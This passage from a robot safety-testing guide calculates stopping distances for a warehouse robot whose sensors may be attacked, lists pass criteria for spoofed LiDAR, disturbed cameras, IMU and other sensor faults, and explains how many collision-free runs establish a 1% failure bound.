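where *v* is the robot's speed, *t* its reaction time, *a* its braking rate, *u* the person's speed and *m* a safety margin. With a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and a margin of 0.3 metres, *S* is about 3.9 metres. A check that needs another half second to recognise an attack raises it to 5.4 metres. A heavy load that reduces braking to 1 metre per second squared raises the original figure to about 5.1 metres, so the test should use the heaviest permitted load.

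If the second sensor detects people reliably only within 2 metres, the same formula limits the robot to about 0.6 metres per second while the LiDAR is under attack. The robot has to slow to that speed before a person comes within 2 metres, so it must either detect the attack or never rely on the LiDAR's longer range.

The manufacturer can then write pass criteria before testing begins. The numbers here are examples that a real assessment would adjust to the site.

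| Condition | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| No attack | At least 98% of picks succeed, with no more than one false stop per eight-hour shift |
| Laser hides a person from the LiDAR | Robot stops at least 0.3 m from a moving dummy in every run |
| Laser creates a false wall | Robot stops or detours without hitting anything, then resumes within 30 seconds of the signal ending |
| Light disturbs a camera | Arm hits nothing, and the robot pauses rather than deliver the wrong item |
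| Sound disturbs the IMU | Robot stays within 0.2 m of its route or stops |
| Timestamps are false | Robot detects the error or slows enough to keep the same stopping margin |
| Gripper reports a false force | Robot neither drops the item nor exceeds its grip limit |

In the tests involving people, it takes 299 runs without a collision to show, with 95% confidence, that the robot hits the dummy in fewer than 1% of runs. At two minutes each, that is about ten hours of testing for one attack. The runs should vary the laser's angle, the lighting, the load and the dummy's clothing, because 299 repetitions of one easy case would show only that the robot can handle that case. Even a 1% collision rate would be far too high in daily use if attacks were frequent, so the acceptable limit also depends on how often the manufacturer expects attacks.
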